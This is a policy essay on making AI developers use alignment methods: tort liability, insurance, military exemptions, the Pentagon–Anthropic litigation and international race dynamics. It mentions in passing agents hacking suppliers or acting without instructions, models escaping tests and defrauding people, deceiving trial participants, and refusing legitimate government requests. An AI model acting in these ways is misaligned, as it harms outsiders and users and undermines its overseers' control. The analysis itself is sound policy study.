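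The parties in *Garcia* agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will not produce a final answer. Ball points out that most injury cases end in a settlement or dismissal and so give later courts no precedent to follow. A settled case about M might make one developer more careful, but the others would not learn from it what the law required. A company may also be unable to pay victims. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, lists Character.ai's bankruptcy among the news of October 2026. People with claims against a bankrupt company usually have to share what is left with its other creditors.

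### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Kahn compares this to laws in many places that make a tiger's owner responsible for anyone the tiger hurts. Strict liability gained support after the "rogue agent" incidents of 2026, in which companies' models acted against outsiders without instructions.

Strict liability would spare victims from proving two of the hardest parts of their case. The supplier in the earlier example would have to show that the agent destroyed its records, but not that a reasonable developer would have used M or that M would have prevented the break-in. The developer would still have a reason to use M, since fewer accidents would mean paying less in damages. It would also have a reason to look for something better, because using M would not protect it from liability.

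Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could discourage open-source AI, and might push developers to compete with their own customers. A developer that has to pay for any harm that occurs in a customer's business may prefer to run that business itself. Ball argues that even ordinary negligence would come close to strict liability for open-weight models, because a lawyer could always say that keeping the weights private would have been safer. Strict liability also wouldn't help in the $10 trillion example, because a developer without enough money can't pay under any legal standard.

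### Charging for near misses

A developer can't pay for a catastrophe after it happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making the developer pay for the risk earlier, in lawsuits over smaller accidents that could have been much worse. For example, an AI system running a drug trial might trick people into taking part and injure some of them. A court would award the usual compensation, then add punitive damages based on the chance that a system that behaves this way would have caused a disaster too large to compensate.

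In the $10 trillion example, the developer's assets leave $9 trillion of the harm uncovered. Skipping M raises the chance of the accident by one in 10,000, so the developer escapes $900 million in expected liability. If skipping M also leads to an average of three extra near misses, courts could make up the difference by adding $300 million to the damages in each. The developer would then face the full $1 billion in expected costs from skipping M and would instead pay the $300 million to use it.

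The main objection to Weil's plan is that a jury would have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, and a small error could change the award by hundreds of millions of dollars. Judges also normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, so the plan would probably need legislation. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If a near miss did $10 million of harm, a $300 million penalty would be 30 times as much. But the court has allowed judges to consider the harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused.

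The plan also depends on near misses happening before a catastrophe. If a model behaved well until it could do enormous damage, courts would have nothing to punish before the damage was done.

### Compulsory insurance

A law could require developers to carry insurance, which would make more money available to victims. Insurers might also enforce M themselves, since they would have to pay for accidents. They could charge more to cover a model trained without M or refuse to cover it, much as the Hartford company inspected the boilers it insured.

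Insurers' ability to pay is also limited. A $300 million technique that cuts the risk by one in 10,000 is worth buying only if more than $3 trillion is at stake. A developer with $1 trillion of its own would therefore need more than $2 trillion of cover. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurance companies, had only about $700 billion in capital in 2024.

The American nuclear industry has faced a smaller version of this problem since 1957. Reactor operators must buy $500 million of insurance for each site and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at about that amount. The Japanese government estimates that the Fukushima disaster cost roughly ten times as much.

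Insurers may also withdraw if they can't predict what courts will do. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment unable to afford insurance, and sometimes unable to get it at all. A proven technique would help insurers distinguish good risks from bad ones, but they would still have no record of past catastrophes to base premiums on.

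### Protection for certified developers

Ball proposes protecting developers from some lawsuits if they join a voluntary certification scheme. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. A certified developer could not be sued over harm that other people caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body could revoke the developer's certificate, and the commission could revoke the private body's license.

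He thinks courts are poorly suited to setting safety standards for frontier AI, because judges and juries have no special expertise and each case depends on its own facts. He also considers lawsuits an expensive way to help victims. By the estimates he cites, only about half the money awarded reaches them, compared with 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries. He compares AI to the telephone network, where someone cheated over the phone can't sue the phone company.

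Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* rejects this kind of bargain, arguing that complying with a federal regime should not give developers immunity or a presumption against liability. A certificate could protect a developer that had met a weak standard, and the race to the bottom that Bullock expects among auditors could weaken the standards too. Ball hopes that the commission's power to revoke licenses would prevent this. The commission would have to be stricter than developers' customers, who might not care how well a certifier did its job.

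Ball's shield applies to misuse by other people, so it would not cover most failures of alignment. He writes that few would dispute OpenAI's liability if one of its models escaped from a test and defrauded strangers. But a legislature could require developers to use M to get the certificate. Developers would then use M if protection from misuse lawsuits was worth more to them than M cost, and those that expected few such lawsuits could stay out. In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a related exchange that would give legal protection to developers that disclosed how they had trained their models (VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025)).

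### Liability in Congress

Most recent proposals would expand liability rather than limit it. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and make developers liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care (Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025)). In October 2026, Representative Trahan circulated a draft CLAIM Act that would make it easier for outsiders to sue when an AI agent harms them (Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026)). A bipartisan group of senators wants both criminal and civil liability for the misuse of advanced models (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

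Senate negotiators have also considered a statutory duty of care, which would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The statute would settle whether a duty exists, but courts would still have to decide whether meeting it required M. In Europe, calls for liability rules have resumed since a proposed directive on AI liability was withdrawn (Jahangir 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

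The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to making developers pay for misalignment itself. It would hold them liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, a plan Hashim and colleagues call "ambitious". If an agent hacked a supplier without instructions, the lawsuit would depend more on what the agent did and what people had intended than on how the developer had trained it. The parties could still argue about intent. For example, if a customer had told the agent to get the lowest price "by any means", the developer could blame the customer for the hack.

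The draft combines lawsuits with safety standards, and the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs says that violations would bring civil penalties. Lawsuits and mandates can strengthen each other. If a statute required M, most states would treat a violation as negligence or as evidence of it, so a victim would no longer need to argue about industry custom. The victim would still have to prove causation, unless the law also changed that rule. Because obeying a safety statute is usually not a complete defense, a developer that had used M correctly could still be liable if it knowingly let its agent lie to suppliers.

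## Would governments and their contractors be exempt?

Legislators often exempt military and intelligence work from safety laws. In July 2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so an alignment mandate that exempted every company with a defence contract would exempt most American frontier developers. A narrower exemption could cover only particular uses, models or duties.

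### What the present rules leave out

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion depends on the purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. But it refers only to AI systems, meaning finished applications. The act's duties on frontier developers apply to the general-purpose models inside those applications, and the act leaves unclear whether a model built only for an army is exempt from them.

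The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024, does not cover national defence. It also lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security interests, provided that those activities respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights obligations. A country can therefore join the convention without adding to its intelligence agencies' existing obligations.

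The United States has no federal alignment mandate, so there is nothing to be exempt from. The closest equivalent is a set of White House instructions from April 2025, which require agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to assess its effects. The instructions do not cover national security systems, which include those used for intelligence work, commanding forces and weapons. Routine payroll software is generally not a national security system, even at the Pentagon.

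California's SB 53 excludes any "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. A developer's safety framework therefore does not have to address the danger that a lawful military operation using the developer's model will kill many people.

### One model with two kinds of customer

Frontier developers usually sell much the same model to everyone. The EU's exclusion then works as follows:

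| What happens | Does the act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells one AI system to both businesses and an army | Yes |
| It retrains a copy and supplies it only to the army | Not to the army's system, but still to the civilian one |
| The police later use the army's version for ordinary law enforcement | Yes, and whoever puts it to that use must make sure it complies |

Under a mandate with the same wording, a developer could not avoid method M by finding a military customer, because it would still need M for the civilian model. But retraining a copy of that model to plan cyberattacks for the military might undo some of M's effect, and the mandate would not require anyone to check whether it had.

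A legislature could close this gap by applying the duty to training instead of sale. Every training run above the threshold would have to include M, whoever ordered it, and a developer that retrained a model for defence would have to apply M again afterwards or obtain a waiver. This would also cover the developer's own use of the model before delivery.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has had a separate version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the relationship broke down after the Pentagon told Anthropic in the autumn of 2025 to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but wanted assurances that the Pentagon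 would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

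The older law, from 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

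The second law, from 2018, has a broader definition that includes the risk that someone will "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny its function. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under this law. The majority held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, rather than for its views on regulation. The court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

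Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop deliberate and deceptive subversion, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology industry association, similarly complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a defence against foreign spies into a way to coerce suppliers.

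On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the designation remained in force.

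### When influence over a model counts as a risk

Both courts considered whether Anthropic could interfere with a model that the Pentagon was already using. The evidence in the California case was that it could not. A model does not change after delivery, and Anthropic can't alter it, switch it off or see what the Pentagon asks it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone relies on it.

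The appeals court's majority thought this missed the point, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." A military that needs current models must keep accepting new training from the developer. The court also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In 2025, for example, the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

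This reasoning is awkward for an alignment mandate because developers use alignment techniques to influence their models. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Training a model to refuse certain requests could fit both definitions. A developer that used M to comply with the mandate might therefore give the Pentagon a reason to exclude that developer under another law.

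The court upheld only one decision, made after a contract dispute, and the law allows the secretary to exclude a supplier but doesn't require it. If every American developer had to use M, excluding developers for using it would leave the Pentagon without a supplier. Congress could also state in the mandate that using M is not in itself a supply chain risk.

Separating the method from the limits it teaches would help. The Pentagon could write the specification for its own version, and the developer could use M to train the model to follow it. A general has as much reason as a civilian to want a model that stays within its orders. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas set aside the idea of a remote off switch and said the Pentagon still had a concern because "the model is unpredictable" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). A technique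 that reliably worked would reduce that unpredictability. The government also feared hidden guardrails that reflected the company's private morality, and inspectors with the training records could look for them.

But M would not settle the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The two disputed restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. A model perfectly aligned with the Pentagon's specification would carry out mass surveillance if the specification allowed it, and only a law on how AI is used could rule that out.

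### The arguments over an exemption

Secrecy is the most familiar argument for exempting military AI. Training data for a defence model might include weapon designs or the names of intelligence sources, and every inspector who handled it could leak it. An enemy that knew how a model was trained might also work out what the model would refuse to do.

Armies also sometimes can't wait for a review. A 30-day delay would be hard to defend if a new model could find an enemy's drones today. When the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation in April, it contrasted "relatively contained" financial harm to one company with judges managing the supply of vital AI "during an active military conflict".

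The military needs models to do things that a civilian rule might forbid. Deceiving the enemy is a normal part of war, so a model built to plan an ambush would fail a test that penalized all deception. This is a good reason to write different tests for military models, but a weaker reason to exempt them from the required alignment technique, because the military would still want its models to be honest with its own commanders.

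The main argument against an exemption is that it would remove the safeguard where a failure could do the most harm. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions may order too much stock if it works for a shop, but it may kill people if it controls weapons. Even a small exemption could also greatly increase the risk that remains under a mandate. Suppose companies train ten frontier models a year, and each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster without the required technique and a 0.1% chance with it. If all ten use the technique, the expected number of disasters is 0.01 a year. If one is exempt, the expected number is 0.019, almost twice as many.

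Exempt work can also harm civilians who have nothing to do with it. The US National Security Agency secretly developed EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. Someone stole and published it, and in May 2017 the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. A misaligned military model might escape without anyone stealing it. A developer could also label a risky experiment as defence research to avoid inspection, then use what it learned, or the model itself, in its civilian business.

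Many arguments for an exemption concern publicity and delay, which a law can treat separately from the duty to use M. American environmental law offers a precedent. In the 1990s, former workers at a secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, sued over the burning of toxic waste there. In 1995 President Clinton exempted the base from waste laws only where they might require it to disclose classified information to unauthorized people. The exemption did not give the base general permission to burn waste, and it needed renewing every year.

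An alignment mandate could use the same approach. Military models would need M, but their records would go to inspectors with security clearances and stay out of public reports. In an emergency, the secretary could waive the requirement for a named model for a few months, after telling the relevant committees of Congress. This would give officials much less discretion than they have under the unpublished White House review framework.

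### Two ways to oversee secret nuclear work

The US Navy's nuclear reactors are under strict safety oversight despite their secrecy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not license them, but a separate organization, Naval Reactors, controls their design, construction, crew training and disposal. Its director serves for eight years, longer than most military appointments, and reports to both the Navy and the Department of Energy. Naval Reactors keeps its own representatives at shipyards, examines crews at sea and has asked the commission to review new designs. The program reports thousands of reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. Congress's auditors examined its health and safety practices in 1991 and found no significant deficiencies.

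The plants that made American nuclear weapons were also secret and self-regulated, with much worse results. Private companies ran them for the Department of Energy and its predecessors, which were responsible for both production and safety. Rocky Flats, a plutonium plant near Denver, had fires in 1957 and 1969. Waste leaked from tanks at Hanford in Washington State, and by the late 1980s the department had shut down its aging reactors there and in South Carolina over safety concerns.

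In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee the nuclear weapons plants from outside the Energy Department. Its five members and their staff can enter the plants, read classified documents and summon witnesses. The board can't order a plant to change anything. It sends recommendations to the energy secretary, who must publicly accept or reject them, usually within 45 days. Congress excluded the Navy's nuclear propulsion program from the board's authority.

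The two programs differed in too many ways to show exactly why one did better. The Navy operated a small number of similar reactors, while the weapons plants handled many dangerous processes in old buildings. But the Navy gave its safety organization real power, and the department let the people responsible for production targets judge whether their plants were safe. Both cases show that inspectors can inspect secure sites thoroughly.

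For military AI, the weapons board is probably the safer model to copy, because no defence ministry yet has an AI organization with the expertise and independence of Naval Reactors. Cleared inspectors would need firm legal rights of entry to replay a model's alignment stage. In 2018 the Department of Energy issued an order that restricted the board's access to information and facilities, and Congress had to pass a law the next year to protect that access. An AI inspectorate should also be able to stop a model, since a secretary who urgently wants the model could reject a recommendation.

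### Suing a defence contractor

Victims of a military AI system would have more trouble in court than the plaintiffs discussed earlier. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. David Boyle, the co-pilot, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict.

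In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that a contractor can escape liability under state law for a design defect in military equipment if it proves three things:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

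The majority reasoned that the government itself usually can't be sued over such design choices, and that contractors would pass the cost of lawsuits on to it by raising prices. The third condition stops a contractor from gaining protection by keeping quiet about a danger.

Suppose the Pentagon orders a model without M because it believes M would slow the model down, and the developer explains the risk of leaving M out. If the model then injures someone because it lacks M, the developer could probably use this defence. The developer's case would be much weaker if the Pentagon had bought an ordinary commercial model. The court gave the example of a helicopter ordered from stock by model number, where the government has no particular interest in which way the hatch opens.

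AI does not fit the first two conditions well, because nobody can specify everything a trained model will do as exactly as engineers can specify a hatch. If the Pentagon approved a training plan and the model later attacked the wrong computers, the developer would have to show that officials had approved the feature that caused the harm. A general instruction to build "a capable cyber agent" would hardly be precise enough.

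The defence in *Boyle* overrides state injury law, so it would not protect a developer from a federal fine for skipping M. If a federal mandate also required military contracts to include M, a developer that left it out without a waiver could not claim that its model met the specifications.

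## Could one country's mandate survive international competition?

Governments often defend military exemptions by pointing to a foreign rival, and competition with that rival is also the most common argument against having a mandate at all. If American developers had to spend time and money on method M and Chinese developers did not, the United States might lose its lead. The most powerful AI might then come from developers who had not used the method.

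### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this fear mathematically. In the model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Here e is the level of enmity between teams, which runs from 0 (nobody minds who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

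Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. The extra danger arises only if that team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. More rivals therefore reduce the expected danger from the cut, while more enmity increases the benefit of winning. In equilibrium, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that figure is above 1. With μ = 2 and the highest enmity, two teams take every precaution, but five teams run a 60% risk of disaster. Halving the enmity lowers the five-team risk to 20%.

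Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team case, the risk rises from zero to 33% if each team knows its own capability, and to 42% if each also knows the other's. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. If the inspectors of an alignment mandate published how capable each developer's unreleased models were, they might make the race more dangerous.

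Adding teams can lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks, but they rarely win when there are many teams. At μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

The model doesn't include a mandate, but its rules imply what effect one would have. Suppose country A leads country B by 0.3, both know it, and the enmity between them is 0.5.

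| | Winner | Risk of disaster | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mandate | A | 40% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Only A requires full safety | B | 30% | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Both require it | A | 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

If only country A has a mandate, a disaster becomes somewhat less likely, because country B can win the race without cutting its own safety much. But A loses the race and would want to repeal the law. Both countries prefer a shared mandate to none, although B does best if A complies and B cheats.

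These figures assume that full safety reduces capability by a whole point. If M provided full safety with a loss of only 0.2, A could comply and still win, even if B took no precautions. Much therefore depends on whether the technique reduces capability by less than the leader's margin.

### Models with different conclusions

In the 2013 model, only the finish matters. *To regulate or not* (2019) adds many rounds of development, in which teams earn money from their products along the way. Faster teams take a larger share of the market, but customers stop using a team's products if they find out it has been unsafe. Suppose an unsafe team works twice as fast as its one safe rival and so takes two-thirds of the market. Ignoring the cost of precautions, it would earn more by being safe if the chance of discovery in each round is above 25%. The risk of losing this income restrains teams in a long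 race, but in a short one the prize at the end may outweigh it.

Governments might also have less to lose from coming second than the race model assumes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives the loser of a safe race a payoff of 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and gives a racing country a 0.85 chance of avoiding disaster. If a disaster is worth 0, racing is worth only 0.85 even when it guarantees victory. A country would then do better to pause and lose safely whenever W is below 0.15. If W is larger, the choice depends on how much racing improves the country's chances of winning.

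Countries could also change W, or the enmity, by agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the race model with a promise to share extraordinary profits. A competitor that expects a share of the profits even if it loses has less reason to cut safety.

### The cost in lead time

One measure of the safety tax is how long a developer would have to wait for growing computing power to cover it. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If M adds a fraction x to the computation, the wait at that rate is ln(1 + x)/ln 5 years.

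| Extra computation | Wait if growth is 5× a year | Wait if growth is 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 9 days | 16 days |
| 10% | 22 days | 38 days |
| 100% | 5.2 months | 9 months |
| 400% | 12 months | 21 months |

The last column uses the growth rate of the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. This may become the relevant figure because longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, and Epoch AI expects the length of runs to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If growth in training computation slows, the same technique will delay developers longer.

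As long as M keeps adding 10%, a developer stays about 22 days behind where it would have been. But if AI is doing much of the research on its successors, a small lead could widen quickly.

This calculation leaves out several factors. Engineers need time to make a technique work, the model may lose some capability, and a 30-day government review would add more delay than the extra 10% of computation. But a developer could pay for more chips instead of waiting. On a $100 million run, 10% is $10 million, a small amount for a frontier developer. A better-aligned model might also save the months a company loses when a release fails its tests.

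In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. A 22-day delay would use up a tenth of that lead, and doubling the computation would use up about three-quarters.

The gap looks smaller on some measures. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, cites ratings in Stanford's AI Index from a site where people vote between two models' answers. The best American model was 39 points ahead of the best Chinese one, so voters would prefer the American model's answer about 55% of the time. But such votes are weak evidence of how well a model handles long tasks or hacks a network. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that China is "probably many years behind" on chips.

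### Leaving the country, or importing a model

A developer might move its training abroad to avoid the law. Building a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years, according to Epoch AI's figures, which is a long time to spend avoiding a cheap technique. Renting foreign computers would be faster. But the home country could follow the EU's example and apply the law to any model offered on its market, wherever it was trained, so the developer could avoid the law only by giving up its customers there.

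Foreign open-weight models are harder to deal with, because anyone can download them. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting other countries with open-source AI. Huxiu reports that Chinese models now process about three times as much text as American ones on OpenRouter, a service that connects programmers to many companies' models. A year earlier, American models had 76% of the traffic. These figures exaggerate the shift, because many large customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, but they show that programmers will readily switch to a foreign model.

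A government could forbid cloud companies and other businesses from running powerful models trained without M. It could also let a cloud company apply M itself, since Li and colleagues trained Alibaba's models with their own technique. Neither rule would stop someone from running a downloaded copy in private.

A large market's rules can also spread abroad. The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies often follow EU rules worldwide, because one product is cheaper to make than two. The effect may be weak for alignment, because if M takes up only a short stage near the end of training, a developer can cheaply make a second version without it. But complying everywhere would also be cheap, so few companies would bother with a second version unless customers asked for one.

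Companies can also stay out of a regulated market. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU and blamed the unpredictability of EU rules. Control over market access gives the EU or the United States little influence over a Chinese developer that earns its money at home and gives its weights away abroad.

### How aviation handles weak regulators

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, governments set minimum aviation standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which now has 193 member states. Each government licenses its own pilots and aircraft, and the others must recognize those licenses if they meet the minimum. This allows an airliner certified in one country to land in a hundred others. ICAO audits how well governments oversee their airlines, but it can't impose fines or ground airlines.

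Countries can penalize poor aviation oversight abroad by restricting flights by the airlines based there. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel while waiting to land in New York and crashed, killing 73 people. Two years later the FAA began to assess whether foreign aviation authorities met ICAO's standards. Instead of examining each airline, it checks whether the country has adequate laws, enough trained inspectors and a record of making airlines fix problems. If the authority fails, its airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States under closer inspection, but they can't add new ones.

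India failed the FAA's safety assessment in January 2014, partly because it had too few inspectors. It hired more and regained its rating in April 2015. Mexico failed in May 2021 and took more than two years to regain its rating. The penalty was mild enough for the FAA to use against friendly countries, but their governments still took it seriously enough to respond.

Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) propose a similar system for AI. An international body would certify countries whose regulators enforced a common standard. Certified countries would bar imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling them specialized hardware. A country might have to apply both restrictions to keep its certificate, so it could not profit by trading with uncertified countries. GovAI's summary of the proposal, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, calls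 the body the International AI Organization and cites ICAO as one of its models.

If the common standard required M, the body's assessors would check whether China's regulator reliably tested for it, and would not have to enter a Chinese laboratory themselves. But enforcement would be harder than in aviation, because officials can stop an airliner when it lands, while a model can cross a border as a download. If a foreign factory used an uncertified model to design a car part, inspecting the part would not reveal that. The proposal is also limited to civilian AI.

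Hardware controls might work better because few companies make advanced chips, but the United States already uses these controls for another purpose. In November 2026 it further restricted China's access to chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. If the restrictions stay in place regardless of what China does about alignment, they give China no reason to require M. They also become less effective as China builds its own chips, and Bessent says China has ordered few of the chips it is still allowed to buy.

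### Where China stands

Chinese officials have their own reasons to want controllable AI. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is not binding, but the same month China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation, along with the life-cycle safety standards described earlier.

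China's commerce ministry also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October, and named preventing misuse as one aim. According to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026), the draft covers restricted models that a company installs overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases. China could use such a system to make M a condition of an export license, but not for models that foreigners can already download.

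The United States and China agreed to new discussions on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). A near-disaster may have made the talks more urgent. Huxiu, citing CNN, reports that American military analysts used a chatbot that spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly identified the ship's cargo as parts for nuclear weapons bound for Iran. Aircraft had already taken off to intercept the ship when a senior analyst rejected the chatbot's finding.

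China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Later that month, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another dialogue in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). As of 17 November, neither country had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

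Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI "under human control" (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump told the other leaders there that he opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, although Xinhua's account does not mention this. The talks so far concern accidents and weapons, and neither government has publicly proposed a common rule on how developers train their models.

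### Finding a hidden data center

If both countries required the alignment technique, each would want to know whether the other was training a model without it in an undeclared data center.

The largest AI data centers are hard to hide. The biggest known one has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and such sites use nearly a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes. Satellites can photograph the construction, power lines and cooling equipment, and infrared cameras can detect the heat. Intelligence agencies can also compare manufacturers' chip sales with the number of chips in known buildings, and they can recruit employees as informants.

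Smaller runs are much easier to conceal. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 32,000 of them could reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws, in 90 days. They would need about 45 megawatts, which is ordinary for a commercial data center, and a photograph of the roof doesn't show what the computers inside are doing. An inspector who accounted for 98% of the chips in the largest known data center would still be missing 30,000. A government could also divide a run among several sites.

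Removing M from a finished model would take even less computation. If it took 1% of the computation, 320 chips could do it in 90 days, and satellites would not detect it. After signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, the Soviet Union built a far larger secret program with tens of thousands of employees, and Western governments learned its true scale only when a scientist defected in 1989. So each side could hope to detect a secret attempt to overtake the frontier, but not every model trained without M or altered to remove it.

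### Self-defeating, or in each side's interest?

Some argue that a national mandate would defeat itself because security is relative. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. By that measure, a country that slows down alone becomes less secure immediately, while the danger from misaligned AI comes later. Both countries therefore reduce alignment work to the minimum. Bessent takes a similar view of American policy. He told CNBC that keeping the technological lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

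The argument assumes that alignment slows the growth of capability, an assumption that *Some Simple Economics of AGI* states openly. It is strong if the required technique delays developers by a year, but weak if it delays them by three weeks and they have a seven-month lead. The argument also assumes that a misaligned model is an asset to the country that built it, but armies need models that follow orders.

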